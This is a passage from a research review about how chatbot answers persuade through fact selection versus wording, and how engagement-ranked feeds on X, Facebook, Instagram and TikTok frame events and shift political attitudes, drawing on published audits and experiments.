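The results challenge the idea that adding more evidence reliably makes a chatbot more persuasive. Chen and colleagues looked for other explanations in 4,790 conversations from the second experiment. They had GPT-5 mini read samples and propose strategies that might explain the differences, which produced a list of ten. GPT-5.2 then rated every conversation on each strategy from 1 to 5. The information prompt raised the ratings for explicit sources, evidence and numbers, but those ratings had almost no relationship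 with attitude change. A one-point rise was associated with a shift of 0.007 on a five-point opinion scale, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain prompt. Open argument against the user's position had the strongest negative association. These patterns are hard to interpret because the user's reactions influence what a chatbot writes next. It may suggest a petition because the user already agrees, or keep arguing because the user still disagrees. The null result for evidence has a similar weakness, since a sceptical user may demand more sources without changing their mind.

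### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Nature*, December 2025), also provides evidence for persuasion by content. Science News describes the experiments. In late summer 2024, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. People whose bot supported the candidate they opposed moved about two to four points out of 100 towards that candidate. Bots that supported a person's own candidate had little effect. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before those countries' 2025 elections and found shifts of around ten points towards the less favoured side.

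In the test most relevant to content, Lin and colleagues barred the chatbot from using facts and evidence. It then persuaded less, which seems to show directly that facts matter, but Chen and colleagues object that the ban may have made the chatbot worse in general. A voter who asks what a candidate's tax plan would cost, and gets an answer with no figures, may decide that the chatbot is evasive or ignorant. The drop in persuasion would then be partly due to a worse conversation. A fairer comparison would also ban something else that chatbots rely on, such as examples or appeals to values, and check whether the ban on facts reduced persuasion more.

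Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, that the chatbots in these experiments gave less reliable facts when arguing for right-wing positions. They suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even when the models are told to be truthful (quoted in Nature Asia, 2025). Participants were also warned that the AI would try to persuade them, and such warnings have reduced chatbots' influence in other experiments. The same facts could therefore have a larger or smaller effect in an ordinary answer.

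### Rewording a single claim

To isolate the effect of style, researchers have to change a claim's wording without changing its meaning. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) tried this in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* with a dataset called FrameRef. They took 191,817 true and false factual claims that earlier researchers had checked against Wikipedia. A language model rewrote each claim in five styles: authoritative, consensus ("it is widely acknowledged that"), emotional, sensationalist and prestige (adding words such as "renowned"). A second model rejected rewrites that changed the main assertion.

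People then judged whether claims were true, without looking anything up. Half of the 2,400 judgments concerned false claims, but participants accepted 63% of all claims. The wording had a statistically significant effect on how often they accepted false claims (p = 0.038) but not true ones (p = 0.23). The effect appeared mainly on topics that people said they knew well, where they were more confident and worse at rejecting false claims.

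De Lima and colleagues found some evidence that style affects belief, but not that any particular style makes a false claim more convincing. They compared acceptance of each wording with a 50% chance level. People familiar with the topic accepted emotional and prestige versions of false claims more often than chance, but they also accepted the original versions more often than chance, 66% of the time. Their acceptance of authoritative and sensationalist versions did not differ from chance. The overall test could therefore mean that some styles make false claims more convincing, that others make them less convincing, or both.

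The rewrites also show how hard it is to change only the style. One original claim says that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The emotional version calls Texas "the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist" and leaves out Dallas. Someone who knew he was from Texas but not which city could reasonably accept this version more readily. The authoritative version begins by citing "a widely recognized authority", which adds a claim about who vouches for the fact. Questions about musicians' birthplaces also differ greatly from political questions, where people have loyalties to defend.

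Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied style with a more practical task. Their 320 participants predicted whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The researchers chose cases in which the model's prediction was the same in all three styles, and the explanations were similar in length.

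Explanations made people follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they were no more accurate overall. More persuasive language did not clearly change accuracy, though in an exploratory analysis it seemed to make people worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. The extreme explanations also contained exaggerated and manipulative language, so the study did not isolate the effect of style. Only about 80 people read each type of explanation, too few to detect a modest effect.

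### Tone, confidence and the source

Tone may affect how people feel about their opponents more than it affects their own positions. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, ran two experiments in which 1,035 American adults talked with a chatbot. One bot argued firmly against the participant's view on a polarised topic such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. Another also argued against the participant's view, but acknowledged other views and asked questions, which psychologists call conversational receptiveness. A third talked about something unrelated to politics.

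Participants who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than those who had talked about something else. The bot's receptive manner reduced affective polarization by making participants warmer towards people who disagreed with them. It also made them readier to admit the limits of their knowledge and more willing to talk across the political divide. So the counterarguments seem to have changed participants' positions, while the manner of delivery changed their attitude to the other side. Content and manner weren't fully separate, though, because a bot that asks questions also draws out more of the participant's own reasoning, which changes the content of the conversation.

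Chatbots often sound sure of themselves, but there is little evidence on whether this makes them more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, a one-point increase in hedging and acknowledgement of trade-offs was associated with 0.117 points less attitude change on the five-point scale. This may be because models hedge more when users raise good objections, rather than because confidence persuades. The human reviewer and the AI rater also agreed less about hedging than about most of the other strategies. An experiment would have to give people the same claims with and without phrases such as "the evidence is mixed", but that phrase is itself a claim about the evidence, so adding it changes the content as well as the style.

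What people believe about a source is separate from both its claims and its wording. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that an AI was no less able to talk people out of conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs when it was described as an expert, implicitly a human one, or when it was made to sound more human. The researchers infer that the facts and evidence are what persuade people, and that a human expert who could assemble the same facts as quickly and present them as calmly would be equally persuasive.

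By contrast, a warning about political bias made a chatbot less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. With the same instructions, it changed fewer minds when participants had read that it favoured the opposing party. The two results are compatible if facts persuade people unless they have a particular reason to distrust the speaker, which such a warning gives them and an "expert" label does not.

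Tailoring a message to its audience seems to add little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages customised to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear advantage for interaction, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message. Hackenburg and colleagues' British study was much larger, so it had more power to detect a difference. Its conversations also gave the models many turns to add claims, while the written message was limited to 200 words, so the advantage of conversation may come partly from its content.

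### Persuasion in everyday answers

In nearly all these experiments, the model had instructions to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) examined what models do without such instructions. They took 40 popular requests for information or advice from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of complicated things. They used these to simulate 6,000 conversations in which a language model played users who, for example, vented, objected or asked for facts. For comparison, they told the AI to be persuasive in some of the conversations. Another model then labelled the replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques.

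All but three of the 7,657 model replies contained at least one persuasion technique; 69% contained a logical appeal and 34% used framing. Among 372 highly rated human comments on the same posts, 63% contained a technique and 23% contained a logical appeal. People relied more than the models did on negative emotion and personal testimony from non-experts, and only people used threats. The models responded differently on mental health, offering encouragement in 53% of replies.

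The figure of almost 100% reflects the definition more than the models, because any answer that gives reasons counts as a logical appeal. The technique was most common, at 82%, in the forum where people ask for simple explanations, which most people would not call persuasion. Longer answers also have more room for techniques than short comments. The audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, like those of political slant, did not measure anyone's beliefs.

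Its more useful finding is that chatbots, by default, argue with reasons and evidence and use fear or social pressure less than people do. If a default answer changes opinions, it will therefore probably do so through which reasons it includes.

### Choosing among true facts

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) lists ways an answer can slant an issue through emphasis, including giving one side more space and detail, burying a point in the middle of a paragraph, choosing loaded labels, and telling an individual's story where a systemic analysis was possible. Labels and placement can change without changing the claims, but giving one side more detail adds claims.

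Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into the centre, and eight true facts bear on it, four in favour and four against. A chatbot's answer gives only the four in favour. A resident who knew none of the facts changes their assessment of the charge because of what they have learned, so the answer persuades them by content. A transport planner who already knew all eight learns nothing. If the planner's opinion also moves, the answer must have changed which facts seemed important, which is framing by emphasis.

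Whether a selected fact works as information or as emphasis depends partly on whether the reader already knows it. This may explain some of the disagreement among researchers. Experiments on unfamiliar topics will tend to find that information matters, because nearly everything is new to the participants. When the same method is used on an issue that people have argued about for years, participants already know more of the facts, so more of any effect will come from emphasis.

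An instruction to persuade also changes what information density means. A model instructed to persuade uses facts to support its side, so making 25 claims instead of 10 gives that side 15 more points. An answer with 12 claims in favour and 13 against would be just as dense but might persuade nobody. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, density and one-sidedness rose together, so the effect they attribute to information could equally come from selecting more facts that favour one side. The results for Shu and colleagues' summaries and Wise and colleagues' defence bots have the same ambiguity on a smaller scale.

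In everyday use, the choice of which facts to include is probably the most important route to persuasion. A default answer has to leave out most relevant facts, and the ones it includes can all be true. Accuracy scores like those that revealed the information prompt's falsehoods would not detect the omissions.

### An experiment that crosses facts with wording

Researchers could separate selection from style with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the two. For the driving charge, half of the participants would read the four facts in favour and half the four against. Within each half, some would read them in favourable wording ("a modest £5 charge") and others in unfavourable wording ("a £5 charge on top of everything else drivers pay"). Every version would have the same length and number of claims. The table shows one possible set of results, with average support for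 the charge measured from 0 to 100.

| | Favourable wording | Unfavourable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in favour | 58 | 54 |
| Facts against | 46 | 42 |

Averaged across the wordings, support is 56 with the facts in favour and 44 with the facts against, so the selection of facts changes support by 12 points. Averaged across the facts, support is 52 with favourable wording and 48 with unfavourable wording, so style changes it by 4 points. In this example, the wording makes the same difference whichever facts people read. If it mattered only when the facts were also favourable, the two would interact, and there would be no single way to divide the effect between them.

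Such a study would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a wording effect of 4 points, assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. It would need about 4,900 to have the same chance of detecting an interaction of that size. The researchers would also need control groups that read a balanced set of facts or nothing, and several topics and texts for each combination, so that the result didn't depend on one well-written paragraph.

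The FrameRef rewrites show that changing the wording could also change the factual claims. Before the experiment, independent readers should therefore list every factual claim in both wordings, and the lists should match. The unfavourable wording above might fail this check because it reminds people that drivers already pay other costs. Replacing it with "a hefty £5 charge" would help, though some readers would still take "hefty" as a hint about how £5 compares with charges elsewhere.

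This design measures the combined effect of the information and emphasis that come from selecting facts. To separate the two, the researchers could first teach another group all eight facts, test that they had learned them, and then show them a summary that stressed four. Nothing in the summary would be new to these people, so any shift in their views would have to come from emphasis or from what they inferred about the writer. Comparing their shift with that of people who saw the four facts for the first time would give an estimate of how much the information contributed.

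## How a feed frames events by choosing what to show

A recommendation feed can frame an event by choosing which posts to show, just as a chatbot can by choosing which facts to mention, but the feed has to be far more selective. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of X (formerly Twitter) write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred.

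### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, which opens by default. In notes that accompany the code, X (2026) describes roughly these steps:

1. The system looks up the user's recent likes, replies and shares, and the accounts the user follows.
2. It gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts, and others come from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another does the same for each post. The system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
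3. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.
4. A ranking model predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying, lingering on it or blocking its author.
5. A formula combines the predictions into a score. The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and adjusts those of strangers' posts.
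6. It sorts the posts by score, keeps the top ones, and removes any that turn out to be deleted, spam or violent.

The formula is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (*w* × *p*)

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the user takes an action, and *w* is the weight the platform gives that action. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. This method is called engagement ranking, whereas a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Platforms that earn money from advertising have a reason to choose weights that keep people on the site.

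X scores each candidate separately so that it can store and reuse the scores. A fourth post about violence at a protest therefore gets the same score whether or not three similar posts are already in the feed. The diversity adjustment in step 5 is based on authors, so it would not affect posts by four different people who all framed the protest the same way.

### Two posts about one event

Suppose two accurate posts describe the same protest, one neutrally and one angrily. The neutral post is slightly more likely to get a like, but the angry one is four times as likely to get a reply. The platform weights likes at 1 and replies at 10. These numbers are invented.

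| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score | Score if only likes count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Angry | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

The neutral post scores (1 × 0.05) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.15, and the angry one scores (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.04) = 0.44. Ranking the angry post first promotes its frame, even though no one wrote a rule about frames. Counting only likes would put the neutral post first. In this example, the angry post ranks higher whenever a reply has more than a third of the weight of a like.

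On X, replies have counted for much more than that. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) cite code from 2023 that weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The ratio seems to have changed little. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code released in December 2026, Peter Mick gives weights of 0.708 for a like and 20 for a reply between two people who follow each other, a ratio of about 28.

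Negative reactions can offset this. Mick puts the current weight for "not interested" at −55.72. If that reaction had a weight of −50 in the example, the angry post would lose its lead once it was about 0.6 percentage points more likely than the neutral post to be marked "not interested". Whether the feed rewards anger therefore depends on whether annoyed readers argue in the replies, which raises the post's score, or dismiss the post, which lowers it.

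Platforms also change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out after the 2023 release. According to Mick, the weight for "not interested" was −43.2 in August 2026 and changed at least four times by December. An audit of a feed therefore describes only the period in which researchers ran it.

### Anger and hostility

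The two-post example shows only that engagement ranking can favour angry posts. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, using data from 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both sources in random order.

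The table compares the ranked tweets with the chronological ones. The standard deviations are for ratings of tweets in the chronological timeline, not for people's political opinions.

| Participants' rating | Difference in the ranked timeline |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
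| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Readers might misjudge the tone of tweets they disagree with, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets' emotions and politics, with similar results. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, but the main political effects appeared among both left- and right-leaning participants.

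Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline. Yet Milli and colleagues' participants preferred the political tweets in the chronological timeline. People can spend time on posts they would rather not see, and a formula that counts only reactions will treat this as approval.

One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 they had rated. The resulting timelines were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's, almost entirely because they had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore make a feed calmer but more one-sided, though a platform choosing from millions of posts might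 find civil posts from the other side that a pool of 20 did not contain.

### Whom people follow and what ranking adds

A feed can also show angry posts because its user follows angry people. Similarly, YouTube studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reached extreme content through subscriptions and links from other sites. Earlier audits had traced paths to such content through recommended channels, and many people had concluded that the recommendations were leading viewers there.

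Comparing a person's ranked feed with their chronological one controls for whom that person follows. But a ranked feed such as For You also includes posts from accounts the person doesn't follow, so the difference between the feeds combines the effect of recommending new accounts with the effect of reordering posts from followed ones.

To isolate the reordering, Epstein and colleagues collected the feeds of 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and looked only at posts from accounts each person followed. They then examined which of those posts X was more likely to promote in the For You feed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition, security and caring, and participants reported how important each value was to them.

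The researchers compared rankings of the values using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. People's own values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so they had chosen accounts that broadly suited them. Their values correlated at −0.15 with the values the feed's ranking promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

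These correlations are weak, but they point in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the ranking did more than reflect whom people follow. It favoured posts expressing conformity, security and tradition over posts expressing caring and concern for others. If the same pattern holds among posts about a single protest, the ranking would present the protest more often as a threat to order than as a response to suffering. Epstein and colleagues did not compare posts about the same event, so this is a guess.

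### Political skew on X and TikTok

Researchers often test a feed for political skew by creating their own accounts, so that they can control what each "user" does. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 such accounts on X from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. A language model operated each account as one of 14 characters, each with a set background and political outlook. For each post, the model could like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

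For You showed these accounts more toxic, polarising, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed did. It promoted right-leaning posts to both left-leaning and right-leaning characters. Left-leaning posts gained no significant advantage overall, and right-leaning characters saw fewer of them in For You than in the chronological feed. Changing an account's stated age, gender or location made little difference on average, though it shifted the results one way for some characters and the opposite way for others.

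A language model may not react to posts as a person would, which would affect what X showed the accounts next. But researchers using other methods have also found a tilt to the right. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), researchers had found that Twitter's ranked timeline amplified right-leaning political content before the company first published its code in 2023.

*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports 323 experiments with accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. The researchers first showed each account either Republican or Democratic videos, and recorded about 394,000 videos between April and November 2024. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations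 that matched the opposing party than Republican accounts did.

The researchers controlled the accounts, so differences in taste between real Republicans and Democrats can't explain the result. If people uploaded more Republican videos, TikTok would have more of them to recommend, which might explain part of it. A skew on either platform also isn't evidence of intent. In the two-post example, a formula that doesn't take politics into account would favour whichever party's posts attracted more replies.

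### How readers and writers change the feed

X's ranking model learns from each user's past reactions, so the posts a feed shows now affect which posts it shows later. If someone replies to three angry posts about a protest, the model is likely to predict more replies to angry posts. The feed then shows more angry posts and fewer neutral ones, so the user has fewer chances to show an interest in neutral posts.

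Epstein and colleagues suggest that such a loop explains why X's ranking suited Democrats less well. In the 24 hours after the researchers collected the feeds, participants from both parties mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their own values. But the posts Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values (−0.07), while those Republicans replied to slightly matched theirs (0.06). If Democrats often reply to object, a formula that weights replies heavily will show them more posts they disagree with.

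The evidence for this explanation is thin. It comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of reactions, which suggests about 65 replies. The accounts in Morosini and colleagues' audit could not reply to posts, yet X still showed them more right-leaning content. Their own replies therefore can't have caused that skew, though other users' replies might have, through their effect on X's ranking.

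Writers also adapt to what gets shared. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* that people were substantially more likely to share posts about political opponents, and that mentioning opponents predicted sharing much better than emotional language did. A politician or news outlet that watches its share counts will notice this and may start to present a budget vote as something the other party did to the country, without anyone at the platform asking for that frame.

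Published weights make it easier for users to adapt their posts deliberately. X released its weights in August 2026, and within days the trade press was explaining how to work with them, in articles such as *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). Mick's analysis also ends with a list of what the ranking rewards and penalises.

Audits probably underestimate the influence of ranking because users adapt to it. If people have learned from years of engagement ranking to write angrier posts, those posts appear in the chronological feed too. Users also follow accounts they discovered through the ranked feed, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that comparing the ranked and chronological feeds at one moment would miss both effects.

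### Language models that read the posts

The basic formula scores a post by how people are likely to react to it. By 2026, large platforms were also using language models to analyse what posts say:

- On Instagram, a large language model analyses the subject and tone of every public post and short video, and Meta uses the results to train its recommendation system. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, described this to investors in July, according to IT之家's *扎克伯格：Instagram会把所有公开帖子喂给大模型，再用分析结果训练算法* (2026).
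- LinkedIn uses embeddings generated by a language model to choose posts from people whom a user does not follow, as Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, reports.
- X has a service called Grox that sorts posts into categories and checks them for spam and violations of its rules.

X's ranking model has the same basic design as its Grok chatbot, but it relies mainly on what the user has liked, replied to and shared. The similarity does not mean that a chatbot reads each post and decides whether it deserves attention.

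Labels based on a post's text can still change its score. Mick reports that Grok now labels posts that push people to reply, share or click. X describes the reply label this way: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." Mick could not confirm that X had switched on the final step. If the angry post in the example ended with "Tell me I'm wrong" and received this label, its score would fall from 0.44 to 0.04, below the neutral post's 0.15. An angry post that drew as many replies without asking for them would presumably keep its score.

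A platform could go further and penalise hostility. Suppose a language model rates the neutral post 0 for hostility and the angry one 0.8, and the formula subtracts half the rating. The angry post's score drops to 0.04, so the neutral post again comes first. Milli and colleagues simulated a milder version. When people wanted two tweets equally, the timeline favoured the one without hostility towards political opponents. Ranking by stated preferences alone had risked giving people more tweets from their own side. The milder version avoided this and greatly reduced hostile content.

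Analyzing the content of posts doesn't change a platform's goals. If Instagram's system can detect that a video is angry and that a user watches angry videos to the end, it can find more of them for that user, including new ones that nobody has reacted to yet. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) reports that Meta told investors its latest update to video ranking had raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. That figure measures how much people used Instagram, not what they learned. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reports that X is developing models that better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading. Such models could promote long, careful posts, but also gripping and misleading ones.

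Users have gained some control over their feeds, but mostly over which topics they see. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* that Instagram now lets people choose topics for their main feed. Asking for more local politics does not specify whether a protest should appear as a story about free speech or about public order.

Labelling also gives language models a new way to influence framing. Chatbots respond differently to "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants", and a model that rates posts for hostility might too. If it rated one term as more hostile, the feed would show fewer posts that used that term, even when they made the same claim as posts that used the other. No published audit has tested a large platform's labels for this effect.

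Such a bias would be hard to find in the code of X's newer system, because it would be in what the trained model has learned. Gregor Wiedemann, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, notes that earlier versions openly contained preferences for Elon Musk's posts and measurements that distinguished Republican from Democratic posts. X now lets outsiders run some of its ranking systems, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. They could submit posts that differ only in wording and compare the scores, but they would have to trust that the released version is the one X uses.

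## Experiments that change people's feeds

Researchers have to alter a feed for a randomly chosen group of users to find out whether it changes their opinions. Some have done this with a platform's cooperation. Others have paid people to change a setting in the app or asked them to install a browser extension that rearranges posts before they appear.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest experiments together from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. Under their agreement, Meta could not block publication of any result, and the academics took no money from the company.

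In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the default ranked feed with a chronological one for some users. The experiment covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023).

Guess and colleagues found that people switched to the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

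One possible reason is that the chronological feed changed several things at once. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* notes that, according to the study's supplementary material, Facebook's ranking showed people less political content from like-minded sources than the chronological feed did. People who switched to the chronological feed therefore saw less incivility but more political content, including more from their own side. If those changes pushed opinions in different directions, the average effect could be close to zero even though each change had some influence.

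*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a second, more targeted experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, Facebook moved down all posts in their feeds from friends, Pages and groups that shared their politics, whether or not the posts were political.

| Share of posts seen | Normal feed | Like-minded sources moved down |
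|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Nyhan and colleagues then compared the groups on eight measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and beliefs about misconduct in the election, and found no significant effect on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and the eighth, on vote choice and views of the candidates, was less precise. The researchers also looked for effects in particular groups, such as strong ideologues and people with poor digital skills, and found none in 272 tests.

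The small amount of politics in people's feeds may explain the result. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median American user saw, and about 55% of those came from like-minded sources. For someone who sees 267 posts a day, the control group's average, that is about ten like-minded political posts, and cutting them by a third removes three or four. The participants saw somewhat more of this material than most users, but they could also hear about politics from television, friends and the rest of the internet. A lack of participants doesn't explain the result, because the sample was large enough to detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD.

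For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources but never increased it. They note that increasing exposure might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them.

### The emergency measures

Meta altered the default feed while these experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to limit false claims about voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. The default feed was the baseline for the chronological one, so the baseline changed partway through.

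Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets. After election day, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency changes may account for much of that gap. If so, the gap is weaker evidence that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

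For a rough estimate of the emergency changes' effect, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts and the ranked feed 59. If the changes had cut the ranked figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. Facebook's ranking would still have shown people less of this content, but the difference would have been about half as large. The true figure is uncertain because the experiment began almost six weeks before election day, the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and a surge of misinformation after the vote may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

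The public knows little about most of the 63 measures. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo he helped write. Facebook reduced the distribution of posts in proportion to its software's confidence that they were hate speech or incitement. It also demoted posts containing keywords linked to voter fraud, but dropped that measure on 30 November and restored it only after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. At least one relevant measure was therefore off during the last three weeks of the experiments.

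Jackson reports that Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, and point out that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggests. They acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This is a fair reply to people who read the study as a verdict on all algorithms, but it doesn't answer the narrower complaint that readers had no way of knowing which version of Facebook's feed the study had tested.

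The criticism weakens the findings about what people saw more than the findings about what they thought. The emergency changes removed untrustworthy news from the ranked feed, which made the two groups' feeds differ more in that respect, and opinions still did not diverge. The changes also reduced hateful posts, which may have made the feeds more alike in other respects, so a test against Facebook's ordinary feed might have produced different results. Nyhan and colleagues' experiment is less vulnerable to this criticism because both of its groups had ranked feeds.

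### Turning X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiments took ranking away from people who had used it for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also included participants who switched from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked For You feed or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks. X was not involved in the study.

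Before the study, 76% of the participants (3,759 people) had been using the ranked feed and 24% (1,206 people) the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments, one on the effect of turning ranking off in the first group and one on the effect of turning it on in the second.

| Measure | Stayed chronological | Turned ranking on | Stayed ranked | Turned ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
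| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The first row is an average score for how much people prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Turning on ranking raised this score by 4.7 percentage points. It also made people 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Volodymyr Zelensky positively.

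Each of these estimates is imprecise. The interval for policy priorities, for example, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. An index that combines all the questions about policy and current events provides better evidence. It moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Partisanship and affective polarization (hostility toward the other party) did not change.

Turning ranking off did not reverse any of this. The same index moved by 0.017 SD, also in the conservative direction. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.04 SD, which rules out a reversal anywhere near 0.12 SD. This half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other half, so a small sample does not explain the lack of a reversal.

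The table also shows that, after seven weeks, people who had turned ranking on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along. We would expect this if the long-term users had made the same shift earlier and kept it. The evidence is only suggestive, because people had originally chosen their own settings, and those who preferred the ranked feed may have been more conservative to begin with.

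Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the average shift, while Democrats' views hardly moved. This suggests that ranking mostly strengthened conservative opinions among people who were open to them, though the sample is too small to settle the question.

Gauthier and colleagues had some participants run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked version, while liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, and posts from news organisations were 58% less common.

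The recordings don't show why X's ranking had this effect. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the system promoted whatever held people's attention, and that conservative posts did this best in this setting. His explanation is plausible, since posts in the ranked feed had far more likes, reposts and comments. But the feed could look the same from outside if someone had deliberately tilted it towards popular conservative accounts.

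### Do followed accounts explain the asymmetry?

According to Gauthier and colleagues, turning ranking off leaves part of its influence in place because people follow accounts they discover through the ranked feed. Someone who follows an activist after seeing posts about the Trump investigations in For You will still see that activist's posts after switching to the chronological feed.

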